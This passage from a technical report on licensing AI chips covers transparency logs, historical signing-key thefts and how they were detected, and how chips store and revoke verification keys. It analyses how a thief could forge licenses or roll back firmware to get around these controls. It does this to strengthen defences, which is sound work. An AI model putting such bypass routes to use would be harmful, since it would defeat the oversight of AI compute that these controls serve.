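If seven of ten witnesses must cosign, any two groups of seven share at least four members, so the system can tolerate three corrupt witnesses. If only five had to cosign, the operator could show one tree to five witnesses and a different tree to the other five, and get both cosigned even if all ten were honest. But requiring more cosignatures makes outages more serious. Under the seven-of-ten rule, the authority could not issue usable licenses while four witnesses were offline.

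Short logging delays would matter little for a license that lasts a week. In an early version of Sigsum's design, a signer waited up to 5 to 10 minutes for a cosigned tree head. Petrie recommends that licenses last for days so that the authority has time to restore a broken connection, and that time would also cover a failure of the log.

An authority would probably have to recruit its own witnesses. Google runs witnesses for testing and trial use but was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks will support its testing witness until December 2029 and change the witness's key every year, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. A chip may stay in service longer than a witness keeps its key, so the authority would have to arrange long-lived keys with its witnesses or be able to replace those keys on chips, as it must be able to replace the license key.

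### Chips that refuse unpublished licenses

With a log, licensing would proceed as follows:

1. The authority enters the license in its issuance record and signs it.
2. It submits a hash of the license to the log.
3. The operator adds the entry, and the witnesses cosign the new tree head.
4. The authority sends the owner the license, the inclusion proof and the cosigned tree head.
5. The chip checks the license signature, rebuilds the root hash, and counts the valid cosignatures.
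6. The authority's monitor compares the new log entry with the issuance record.

A thief who has only the license key can't get past step 5 without publishing the forgery. To keep it secret, the thief must also corrupt the log and enough witnesses. This protection covers smuggled chips that aren't on any inspector's list, because they also need published licenses. It also helps with Petrie's 2025 design, in which a chip that loses power loses all evidence of past licenses, because the log keeps that evidence.

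A forged license still works after it is published in the log. A monitor may find the forgery within minutes, but by then the chip may have loaded it, and the authority can't revoke it. Limiting each license's allowance therefore still matters. If chips accept at most a week's allowance at a time, the thief has to publish a new forgery for every chip every week.

Syta and colleagues expect witnesses to deter attackers who need secrecy, but some thieves may not need it. A government that had openly seized a data center, for example, would lose little by publishing its forgeries. The authority could make forgeries harder to publish by having the log accept entries only through a separately protected account, which a thief would also have to break into. The log would then in effect be a second signer, and whoever ran it could also block genuine licenses.

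If chips do not check for proof that a signature was logged, a thief can sign licenses without publishing the signatures. The log might still expose an intruder who signs licenses through the authority's own systems, if those systems publish every signature automatically, but it would not expose a thief who signs with a copied key on another computer.

Firmware signatures need to be logged too, because under Petrie's 2024 design a thief with the firmware key could sign a version that ignores the log. The component that loads the firmware would have to check for proof that its signature was logged. A software library called *boot-transparency* is meant to let a bootloader, the program that starts a system, do this even without a network connection. Whether chips already sold could gain this check depends on which parts of their startup process can still be changed.

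Firmware signatures are much easier to monitor than licenses. A manufacturer makes relatively few releases and can list them all publicly, so anyone could notice a signature for an unlisted version. Syta and colleagues add that witnesses could check that only one official file exists for each version number. That would make it hard to send a special version to a few targeted customers.

Checking a proof takes little computing power. Möller wrote a checking library in 1,374 lines of C and ran it on the TKey, a small USB security device with 128 kibibytes of memory. Checking a proof and then signing a message took about 15 seconds. That delay would be acceptable for a daily license, and the control processors inside AI chips are likely to be faster.

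Petrie's security blocks are a harder case, because they are tiny and use most of their circuitry to check a single signature. CoSi's combined signature would suit them better than a list of separate ones, although a block would also need a way to allow for absent witnesses. The log would also grow quickly, since Petrie's example fleet of a million chips would add two billion entries a day. The authority could instead build a small hash tree from each chip's thousand block licenses and publish only the tree's root hash. Each block would then need up to 10 extra hashes to connect its license to the published entry.

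### Offline delivery and customer privacy

Isolated data centers can use a log without connecting to it, because the proof can travel in the same file as the license. Each cosignature in the *tlog cosignature* specification takes 72 bytes, 64 for the signature and 8 for the time. Seven cosignatures, the log's signature, and a 928-byte inclusion proof total about 1.5 kilobytes, small enough to email or carry in on a memory stick. However, an isolated chip receives only the one tree head in that file and cannot compare it with those received elsewhere, so its protection against a split view depends entirely on the witnesses whose keys it stores.

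A public list of licenses could reveal who owns which chips and how heavily they use them. Web certificate logs publish full website names, which lets the websites' owners search for unauthorized certificates. Each entry in a Sigsum log contains only a 32-byte hash of the signed data, a 32-byte hash of the signer's public key and a 64-byte signature, according to a poster by Möller. At 128 bytes per entry, a year of daily licenses for a million chips would take up about 47 gigabytes.

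Hashing alone does not hide a license whose contents are easy to guess. An outsider could combine a known device ID with likely license numbers and allowances, hash each combination, and look for a match in the log. Adding a long random number to every license prevents this, and licenses in the 2025 design already depend on one. Observers could still count entries and note their times. For example, ten thousand extra licenses a day might indicate a new data center. An authority could make such patterns harder to see by submitting entries in large batches on a fixed schedule.

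Hashing the log entries protects privacy but makes outside scrutiny harder. Chip owners and foreign governments could see how many licenses the authority had signed, but they could not recognize a forgery without the issuance record. The authority could let independent auditors compare the log with that record in confidence. If the authority found a forged entry, it would know that someone had misused the key, but it could not tell from the hash which chip the license was for.

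### Devices that sign only what is already logged

Some hardware can't check proofs of logging because it is too slow or because a standard leaves no room for a proof beside the signature. For such hardware, Sigsum's developers built sign-if-logged, a tool that moves the check to the signer's side. *TKey sign-if-logged pre-release* (Möller, 2026) describes a process with two keys. The signer signs a file with an ordinary key and submits that signature to a log. The signer then passes the proof of logging to a TKey, which checks it and signs with a second key that stays inside the device. Users need to check only the second signature. Sigsum released version 1.0.0 of the tool later in 2026.

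An intruder who controls the computer attached to an ordinary hardware security module can collect signatures in secret. With sign-if-logged, the intruder would have to publish each request first. This requirement is difficult to remove, because the TKey derives its signing key from its built-in secret, its program, the list of trusted logs and witnesses, and the list of approved submitters. Changing any of these gives the device a different key, and chips would reject its signatures.

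The tool doesn't help once someone has copied the signing key, because only the device enforces the rule about logging. A thief could sign on any other computer without publishing anything, and chips that check only the signature would accept the result. Sign-if-logged therefore protects only against misuse of a key that is still in its device. Chips that check proofs themselves also protect against a copied key.

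Outsiders have to trust the signer's claim that the key is in such a device. Möller would like future hardware to offer a way to prove it. The key also can't be backed up on a second device, because it depends on a secret unique to one TKey, so an authority that lost its only device would lose the key. The authority could prepare several devices in advance and have every chip trust all of their verification keys, but a thief would then have more devices to target.

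The tool's slowness would limit its use for licenses. Möller reports that checking a proof takes 20 seconds or more. At 20 seconds per signature, one device can sign 4,320 licenses a day, and signing a million a day would take 232 devices. The tool is better suited to firmware, because there are far fewer releases to sign.

Möller also built a prototype signing device for log operators. It stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof, which takes about 0.7 seconds. An intruder who controlled the log's computer could not use the device to sign a split view, but someone with physical access to the device could, by restoring an older copy of its memory.

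### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numeric addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Someone who had a matching private key and could intercept traffic might have impersonated the service to any device that trusted Fina. Fina was on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities but not on those of Apple, Android, Mozilla or Chrome.

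Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack. Fina told Cloudflare that it had entered the wrong address during internal tests and had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Perincic writes in Fina's incident report, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, that Fina learned of the problem from Microsoft.

Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could have found them. Cloudflare operates such logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about unauthorized certificates, but the company began to investigate only on September 3, 2025, 563 days after Fina issued the first one. Someone had posted about the certificates on Hacker News two days earlier, and Cloudflare's staff had mishandled two direct reports before they noticed a message to a public mailing list.

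Cloudflare gave three reasons why its own monitoring had failed. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. The company also did not filter alerts well enough, and it had too many names and certificates to review by hand. Finally, it had not turned on alerts for all of its domains because they were so noisy.

Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not, so they would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had never logged them. If an authority's chips did not check for proof that a signature was logged, the authority would need similar luck to discover a stolen key, and a thief is much less likely than a careless tester to log signatures voluntarily.

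Fina's own staff made these signatures, but a thief's would have looked the same in the log. Only someone who knew which certificates Cloudflare had requested could tell that they were unauthorized. A licensing authority would have an easier job than Cloudflare, because software could compare the log entries for its key with a single record of the licenses it had issued. But if that record omitted one genuine license in a million, a fleet of a million chips would set off a false alarm every day. The authority would have to investigate each alarm promptly to keep its staff from ignoring them.

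A dishonest official could avoid the alarm by entering licenses for a fictitious customer in the issuance record, because the log and the record would then match. Catching this would require a second reader with independent knowledge, such as a chip manufacturer that can compare the licensed customers with its own sales.

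## How thefts of signing keys have come to light

No chip-licensing authority is known to exist, so there are no known thefts of such an authority's keys. But thieves have stolen or misused the keys of companies that sign logins and website certificates, and investigators have worked out who noticed, how, and how long it took.

### A customer's alarm

The best-documented case is the theft of a Microsoft key by Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, reconstructs the case almost day by day in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

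Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for personal email accounts, and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand. After a large cloud outage linked to that process in 2021, the company stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic alert for signing keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

Because of a second mistake, the mail system accepted the key for company and government accounts, not just the personal accounts it was meant for. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the mail system's developers assumed that a shared software library checked which accounts each key could sign for, but it checked only the signature. Storm-0558 could therefore open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

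The first known access dates from May 15, 2023. Earlier access can't be ruled out, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The group entered mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Security staff at the State Department noticed odd activity on June 15. The next day, a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", set off several alerts. The rule analyzed a log of programs' access to mailbox items, which staff used to look for programs that departed from their usual behavior. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before. Staff rated the event as moderate and contacted Microsoft the same day.

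Few other victims could have done this, because only customers with a premium license could see that log. Many of the affected organizations had not paid for the license, according to Uren (2024) in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft’s ‘Cascade of Security Failures’ + Supply Chain Compromises*. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few of those that had paid examined the log in detail.

For the next ten days, Microsoft wrongly assumed that the group had stolen users' credentials or broken into their devices, as most such intruders do. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its own investigation collecting victims' devices. A forged token passes the same signature check as a genuine one, so investigators saw nothing in the signature to make them suspect the key.

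On June 26, Microsoft found that the tokens carried signatures from the 2016 key and had not come from its login system. Milner and colleagues call this kind of evidence acausal, meaning a message that its supposed sender never sent. The tokens also broke Microsoft's own rules, because the 2016 key was no longer supposed to sign anything. The Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have detected or stopped the intrusion without a customer's help if it had set up an alert for tokens that did not match how it generated them.

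The Board dates the invalidation of the key to June 24, two days before that discovery, but elsewhere says Microsoft identified the key first, so the order is unclear. Invalidating the key made detection easier because Microsoft's systems no longer signed with it, so any signature from it had to be the intruders' work. The group kept trying to make tokens with the invalidated key, which helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had spread.

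### A theft without an explanation

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key, ranging from an insider who stole it during its creation to an adversary with a quantum computer. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Nine months later, the company still could not say how or when the key had been stolen.

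In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation of how the hacking group Storm-0558 obtained a Microsoft signing key. In this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory, that contained the key. Staff moved the dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to it. Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself because it had not kept them long enough.

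Microsoft corrected this explanation in March 2024, saying that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis remained a less specific version, that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and the group found it through the engineer's account. Given the correction, Uren considers the crash-dump theory no more than possible. As of December 2026, Microsoft does not appear to have published a more definite finding.

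If the theft did happen in 2021, the group had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. The Board considers losing a key by unknown means far more serious than a loss with a known cause, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness that led to the loss. A licensing authority that didn't know how its key was stolen might install a new key on every chip and then lose that one in the same way. As a precaution, Microsoft issued its new keys from infrastructure that it considered safer.

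### A repaired test and a browser warning

The Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar first detected its intruder by checking its records. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports on an investigation of the break-in for the Dutch government. The intruder issued the first false certificate on July 10, 2011. Nine days later, DigiNotar restored a routine automated test that had stopped working, and the test found a mismatch between the certificates DigiNotar's servers had issued and its back-office records. An authority could detect forged licenses the same way, by comparing them with its issuance record, but detection could be similarly delayed if nobody noticed that the comparison had stopped running.

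DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of July its staff believed they had contained the incident. But they had missed one that covered every address under google.com. In August, someone used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. On August 28, a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum about a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had blocked the page because it runs an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites.

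The intruder had taken over all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers, which also stored their own logs, and had tampered with the records. Hoogstraaten and colleagues listed 531 false certificates but could not call the list complete. They also warned that the intruder could have given a false certificate the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. On September 1, DigiNotar therefore changed the server that answers browsers' queries so that it reported only certificates on a list of known good ones as valid, which effectively revoked any false certificates that had not been found.

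DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, and the investigators describe the intruder using them there rather than copying them. The forgeries therefore left traces on the company's servers. A thief who copied the keys and signed on another computer would have left no such traces for the repaired test to find.

### Stolen secrets at RSA and Gemalto

Two well-known cases involve secrets shared between a device and a server, not signing keys, but they show other ways a theft can be discovered. The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing code. A server can produce the same code because it holds the same secret as the token. In March 2011, an employee noticed an outgoing stream of data with an unusual profile and shut down production systems, according to the podcast Malicious Life, which interviewed two former RSA executives. RSA needed nearly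 three days to confirm that the stream had contained SecurID secrets.

The file was encrypted, and accounts differ on whether the thieves could read it. IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reported that RSA said in June that information from the theft had been used in an attempted attack on the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) dates that attack to May. Ten years later, Sam Curry, RSA's technology chief when the theft happened, told Malicious Life that the company had concluded in October 2011 that the thieves probably never obtained the decryption key. The June statement deserves more weight because RSA made it at the time and against its own interest, whereas it chose not to publish the October finding.

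In February 2015, The Intercept reported on leaked documents that described an operation by American and British intelligence to take the secret keys in SIM cards. Gemalto, a maker of SIM cards, said it was unaware of a possible theft until The Intercept contacted it, and its first search found no sign of a breach, according to The Next Web (2015).

Six days later, Gemalto presented a fuller investigation, which connected the documents with two intrusions it had detected in 2010 and 2011, according to a second report by The Next Web. Gemalto accepted that an operation had probably taken place, but said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve phone companies named in the documents, including a Somali carrier that had supposedly lost 300,000 keys. Gemalto had commercial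 reasons to play down the damage, and after four years it may not have had the logs needed to determine how many keys, if any, were stolen.

Intruders also target the systems that sign software. A Russian developer noticed suspicious activity in its network and contacted the security company Kaspersky in June 2025. The investigators found that intruders had controlled a code-signing server and other development systems for months, according to The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026). This case resembles the theft of a firmware key more closely than the others do, because people rely on the developer's signature when they decide to install signed software.

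| Case | Who noticed | Sign | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | A customer, the State Department | Unusual access to mailboxes | 31 days from first known use; 42 until Microsoft recognized the forgery |
| DigiNotar, July 2011 | Its own staff | Certificates that did not match office records | 9 days from the first false certificate |
| DigiNotar, August 2011 | A Gmail user | Browser warning | 49 days from the first false certificate |
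| RSA, 2011 | An employee | Odd outgoing data | Noticed during the theft; nearly 3 days to confirm |
| Gemalto, 2015 | Journalists | Leaked documents | About 4 to 5 years from the intrusions |
| Russian developer, 2025 | Its own staff | Suspicious activity in its network | Months |

These delays probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table can include only discovered thefts. Five of the six discoveries depended on the thief using the key or the certificates, or on activity inside the victim's network. A thief who copied a license key and waited to use it would have given investigators much less to find.

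### Clues that would carry over to chip licenses

The hacking group Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers to read any mail. The US cybersecurity agency CISA imitated the group's method and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in the mailbox log. Microsoft therefore had the evidence, even though nobody there was looking for it. A thief with a stolen license-signing key, however, can sign a license, load it into a chip and run the chip without sending anything outside the building. This would leave an unavoidable trace only on chips that refuse unpublished licenses, because the thief would have to publish the license first.

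Complaints from victims would also be rarer, because the owner of a chip running on a forged license usually benefits from the license. An authority could expect complaints mainly when a thief used the key for sabotage.

The transfer that RSA's employee noticed was large because the stolen file held secrets for the company's many customers. A typical elliptic-curve private key is only 32 bytes long, so the volume of traffic would not reveal its theft. An authority might still notice the intruder breaking in, or see an unexplained request to export a backup of the key.

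A careless thief may also leave evidence by testing a forgery. DigiNotar's intruder appears to have checked the status of a false Yahoo certificate eight times with the company's own server, and the first three queries about the Google certificate came from an address that had also connected to DigiNotar's network. These queries later helped investigators trace the intruder to Iran. Someone who forges chip licenses can test them privately on a single chip, so an authority would learn of the test only if the chip later reported it accurately.

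Watching for signatures from a retired key, as Microsoft did, would work better. After a key replacement, the authority has no reason to sign with the old key, so any newly made license that carries its signature is a forgery. Chips that have accepted the new key could report attempts to load such licenses. The chips' owner might suppress those reports, but investigators could also look for the licenses on seized computers or in intercepted messages. They could recognize a forged license without the issuance record.

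### What intelligence agencies could find

For chips in hidden data centers, an authority might have to rely on intelligence. Gemalto's case began with leaked documents, and a defector could likewise reveal that a government had a copy of a license key. Such a source does not depend on accurate reports from the chips, and it could reveal a theft before the thief had used the key, when no technical check could have detected it.

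Seized equipment can be more informative than an interview. On June 21, 2023, US officials used a legal order to obtain a copy of the disk from a rented server that Storm-0558 was using. The copy gave the State Department details of the group's activity and led to the discovery of another compromised account. Microsoft also obtained the software the group used to sign its tokens. A similar seizure from someone forging chip licenses might turn up the signing program, a list of chips or the key itself, but officials can seize a server this easily only if it is in a country that will cooperate, and the thief could keep everything in their own country.

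Intercepted messages are most likely to help reveal a theft when the thief supplies many data centers. Under Petrie's 2025 design, a thief who keeps the key in one place must exchange random numbers and licenses with every data center, perhaps every day. Giving each data center its own copy of the key would remove this traffic, but it would also create more copies that a defector could take or a raid could uncover.

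An agency might also learn from power use, heat or an informant that an adversary's supposedly disabled chips are running. This would be strong evidence that licensing had failed, but the cause could be a stolen key, a disabled meter or old firmware with a known flaw. Petrie argues that physical attacks are hard to repeat on thousands of chips, so if tens of thousands started running again within a week, a stolen key or a software flaw would be more likely than hardware tampering. To tell which, the agency would need a license file or one of the chips.

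### Uncertain evidence and secret sources

A credible report can still leave a theft unlikely. Suppose analysts put the chance that someone has stolen the license key at 1%, and an informant then says that someone has. If such a report is 20 times as likely after a real theft as without one, the odds of a theft rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or a probability of about 17%. Few authorities would replace the keys on a million chips at that probability, given the harm a mistaken revocation could do. A second report of the same quality would raise the probability to about 80%, but only if it was independent of the first. Two informants may have heard the same rumor, and an adversary who wanted to disrupt licensing could plant a false one.

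At 17%, the authority could take less drastic steps, such as inspecting more chips, issuing smaller allowances to limit stockpiles, or generating a new key and preparing the update without sending it. None of these would require it to announce a theft it could not prove.

Even when the evidence of a theft is conclusive, publishing it could expose the informant. The best proof is a copy of a forged license, which under Petrie's 2024 design identifies the chip it was made for. If the authority published it, the thief would know which data center it came from and could look for the informant among the few people who had handled the file. Publishing a license from the 2025 design might be just as dangerous, since the thief could trace it by searching for the random number it contained.

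Publishing the forgery might not convince outsiders anyway, since they would have to trust the authority's record of what it had issued. An intelligence agency could therefore lose a source inside the thief's organization without settling the dispute. It might prefer to tell inspectors where to look, so that the authority could find a second forgery by ordinary means and publish that one. An authority that regularly replaced its keys could also replace them early without explaining why.

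### Acting at once or watching the thief

An authority that knows of a theft can start replacing the key immediately, or it can watch the thief first. In 2023, Britain's cyber agency had to weigh shutting down the compromised systems against leaving them running to study the intrusion and make sure that Storm-0558 could not get back in if the first repairs failed.

RSA's analysts left the intruders in the network for a time to watch them. Curry defends this choice, provided that the company can still protect its customers. The intruders worked hours almost exactly 12 hours offset from RSA's, which was one of the signs that pointed to China. Shortly before RSA planned to evict them, the analysts discovered a second, more skilled group that had broken into the first group's operation. RSA might have missed the second group if it had acted as soon as it found the first. Curry is the only source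 for these details, which he gave on a podcast made in collaboration with Cybereason, his employer at the time.

Delay can be harmful even when it is unintentional. The State Department had found six compromised accounts by June 19, 2023. Between June 21 and 24, while Microsoft was still looking for the cause, the intruders got into six more.

With chips, the drawback of watching is that the thief keeps computing in the meantime. Suppose a thief runs 10,000 chips at 40% of their capacity, and each can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100. In 30 days they would complete about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as many as the training run that Shavit's inspections were meant to catch. If the thief was running only a few dozen chips, a month of watching would allow little computing and might reveal how the key had leaked, which could help the authority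 avoid losing the replacement key too.

Replacing keys on many chips takes preparation, so the authority could watch how the stolen key was used while engineers built and tested the update, and lose nothing by doing so. It would need to decide in advance when to stop waiting, such as on a set date or after a jump in the number of forged licenses, because investigators could otherwise always argue for another week.

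### Telling chip owners

The authority eventually has to tell chip owners, since many of them would have to install the new key. DigiNotar did not disclose its break-in when it found false certificates in July 2011, and attackers intercepted Iranian users' traffic in August. The company was bankrupt by late September.

RSA went public 21 hours after confirming the theft. One executive had pointed out that no law or contract required the company to disclose it, but RSA's chief, Art Coviello, decided to do so anyway. RSA wrote in an open letter that the stolen information "could potentially be used to reduce the effectiveness" of SecurID, but did not say what the information was. Customers had to judge their risk without knowing whether the thieves could copy their tokens.

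Early explanations can also be wrong. Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that its crash-dump account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024. The Board objected that this left customers without essential facts for judging their own risk. An authority could avoid this by announcing the theft as soon as it was ready to act and saying that it did not yet know the cause.

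Owners also have to believe the warning. Some of Storm-0558's victims thought Microsoft's messages were spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly. The FBI eventually arranged to notify every account owner it had identified. Chip owners would have even more reason to be suspicious, because a thief could use the stolen key to sign a false replacement notice. The authority would need another way to prove that its notice was genuine, such as a separate key it gave owners in advance.

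## Where a chip stores the keys it trusts, and which can be changed

A chip checks signatures with verification keys. These keys are public, so reading them does no harm, but an owner who could write a new one into a chip could sign licenses for that chip. Designers therefore make verification keys hard to change, which can also prevent an authority from replacing one after the matching signing key is stolen.

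The table lists the main places to keep a verification key, from the most permanent to the easiest to change.

| Location | Adding a key | Revoking a key | Who can authorize it | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit wiring | Only in newly built chips | Impossible | Chip designer | No replacements |
| Fuses, one key | At the factory, once | Impossible | Manufacturer | No replacements |
| Fuses, spare slots | At the factory | Burn a fuse beside the key | Varies; often the holder of another stored key | Four slots allow three replacements |
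| Signed firmware | Install new firmware | Raise the rollback counter | Holder of the firmware key | Steps left in the counter |
| Certificate | Deliver a new certificate | Raise a counter for certificates | Holder of a higher key | Steps left in that counter |

### Keys in the wiring

The 2025 design builds the key that verifies licenses into the circuit of every security block. Petrie prefers this to writing the key into antifuses after manufacturing, when someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose. But nobody, including the authority, can change the wiring later. If a thief copies the license key, every chip built to match it will accept forged licenses for as long as the chip works. The authority can only ask the manufacturer to build a different key into future chips. Using a separate key for each batch would limit how many chips one theft affects.

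### Keys in fuses

Firmware keys usually depend on fuses. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the common arrangement. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent hash of the verification key, and firmware arrives with the full key and a signature. The boot ROM, a small program that nobody can change after manufacturing, hashes the key and compares the result with the stored hash. If they match, it uses the key to check the signature.

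Storing only a key's hash saves space. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* gives 2,592 bytes as the size of a verification key for ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A key on a large elliptic curve takes 133 bytes. A 384-bit hash of either key takes 48 bytes.

A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so nobody can turn one key's hash into another's. About 192 of the hash's 384 bits are already 1, and the new hash would need a 1 in each of those places. The chance that a given key's hash does is about one in 2<sup>192</sup>.

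To allow replacements, the manufacturer can store several keys at the factory, with a revocation fuse for each. A chip with four slots allows three replacements, and then it must keep using the last key. An authority that changed keys every year would reach the last one at the start of the fourth year, but Petrie's calculations assume that chips run for five years.

Designers have to decide whether anyone can revoke a chip's last key. Nvidia's *PKC Key Revocation* covers the company's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and other devices. Jetson Thor has 16 key slots and Jetson Orin has three, and neither can revoke its final key. This prevents a mistake or an attack from leaving a device with no usable key, but it also means the device will continue to trust that key if it is stolen. If a governed chip allowed its last key to be revoked, the authority could permanently disable the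 chip, but so could anyone else who learned how to trigger the revocation.

A Jetson Orin accepts software signed with any key that hasn't been revoked, so a thief who copies a spare private key can use it immediately, even if the manufacturer never has. Storing the private keys separately reduces the risk that a single break-in could make every spare worthless. Leaving the spares unused also helps with detection, because any signature from a key the manufacturer has never used must be a forgery.

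### Caliptra's list of keys

Caliptra is an open design for the security circuitry inside data-center chips, including GPUs and AI accelerators. AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to its specification, which the CHIPS Alliance (2025) publishes. A Caliptra chip stores one hash that covers a whole list of the manufacturer's keys. The list has room for four elliptic-curve keys, plus either four ML-DSA keys or 32 keys for LMS, another quantum-resistant scheme. At startup, the boot ROM does the following:

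1. It hashes the key list that came with the firmware and compares the result with the fuses.
2. It checks that the key the firmware names as active matches an entry in the list.
3. It looks at the revocation fuses and stops if that key's fuse has burned.
4. It verifies the signature.
5. It compares the firmware's version number with the rollback counter.

The factory writes the hash of the list, but the revocation fuses can still be burned after the chip is deployed. An attacker who could freely burn these fuses could disable a chip by revoking all its keys. The CHIPS Alliance therefore requires chip makers to control who may burn them, but leaves the method to each company.

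Switching keys also interrupts the chip's work. Caliptra can normally update its own firmware while the chip is running, but the boot ROM rejects any such update that changes the active key. The operator has to power the chip off and restart it instead.

After the restart, the authority would want proof that the chip has stopped accepting the old key. Caliptra's startup measurements, which feed its attestations, include the active key's number and the rollback counter's value but not the revocation fuses. An attestation could therefore show that a chip had started with key 2 even though it would still accept key 1. The manufacturer would need to have the firmware read those fuses and report them separately.

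Caliptra can also require a second signature from the chip's owner. This protects a cloud company that owns the chip from unwanted firmware, even if the manufacturer signed it. It would not protect a licensing authority from the cloud company, which holds the second key.

A newer version of Caliptra has room for more keys. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists 16 slots for hashes of key lists, and each slot has its own revocation fuses. If each list held four elliptic-curve keys, a chip would have 64. According to the guide, the manufacturer fills the slots at the factory, so the supply of keys is still fixed.

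### OpenTitan's slots

OpenTitan is an open-source design for security chips. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the Earl Grey version stores four elliptic-curve keys and four keys for SLH-DSA, a quantum-resistant scheme. One slot of each kind is for testing and repair, which leaves three of each for normal use and allows two replacements.

Each slot can go from blank to provisioned to revoked, but never backward. The factory locks the keys because an attacker might otherwise weaken one by burning extra bits. It leaves the fuses that record each slot's state unlocked so that someone can revoke a key later. During startup, software signed by the chip's maker blocks access to those fuses before the owner's software runs, so malicious owner software can't revoke the keys and disable the chip.

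### What Nvidia has documented

Nvidia has published less about its data-center GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a root of trust on the GPU, which is the circuitry that starts the chain of security checks. It relies on a key fused into the GPU, and the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

On some boards, key revocation depends on a second chip, the CEC. During a shortage of CECs, Nvidia began selling versions of the A100 80GB PCIe and five other boards without one. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* explains that these versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost key revocation and firmware attestation. Nvidia could therefore revoke a stolen firmware key on one board but not on another with the same product name. Only the part number distinguishes the two versions,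 so an authority's register of chips would need to include it.

The H100 also has a CEC. According to the product brief that Petrie quotes, the CEC provides key revocation on the H100 NVL. Dell's *PowerEdge* support note describes separate firmware updates for the CEC on another version, the H100 SXM5. Replacing a firmware key might therefore mean updating two chips on every board. Nvidia does not appear to have published how many key replacements its data-center GPUs allow, or what authorizes one.

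### Keys inside signed firmware

Petrie's 2024 design stores the authority's verification key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. To replace the license key, the manufacturer releases firmware with a new verification key. The chip doesn't need a spare slot, and nobody has to choose the new key before the chip leaves the factory.

A thief with the firmware key could make the same change, but the wiring of the 2025 design prevents both the thief and the authority from making it. The 2024 design is therefore better if the main worry is theft of the license key, while the 2025 design is better against theft of the firmware key and physical tampering.

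Installing new firmware does not by itself permanently remove the old key. Suppose firmware version 7 trusts license key A, and someone steals A. The manufacturer releases version 8, which trusts license key B instead. An owner installs version 8, proves to the authority that it is installed, and then reloads version 7. The chip accepts version 7 because the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid, and the chip then accepts forged licenses signed with A.

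A rollback counter prevents this. Once the counter reaches 8, the chip rejects version 7 even though its signature is genuine. The exposure window is the time from the theft of a key until a given chip stops accepting signatures made with it. In this example, the window ends when the counter rises, which may be weeks after the owner installs the update.

Key slots in fuses can need the same protection. Nvidia's Jetson Orin instructions tell manufacturers to turn on a similar one-way ratchet, because running earlier software would compromise a key's revocation.

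Data-center hardware commonly has a way to block old firmware. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that writes shared hardware specifications, requires devices to have a way to revoke firmware the manufacturer has already signed. Nvidia added firmware revocation to its GPUs with the Turing and Ampere generations. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, operators who use its Secure AI feature on HGX Hopper systems with firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Customers therefore already accept some updates they can't undo.

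### How a rollback counter works, and how it fails

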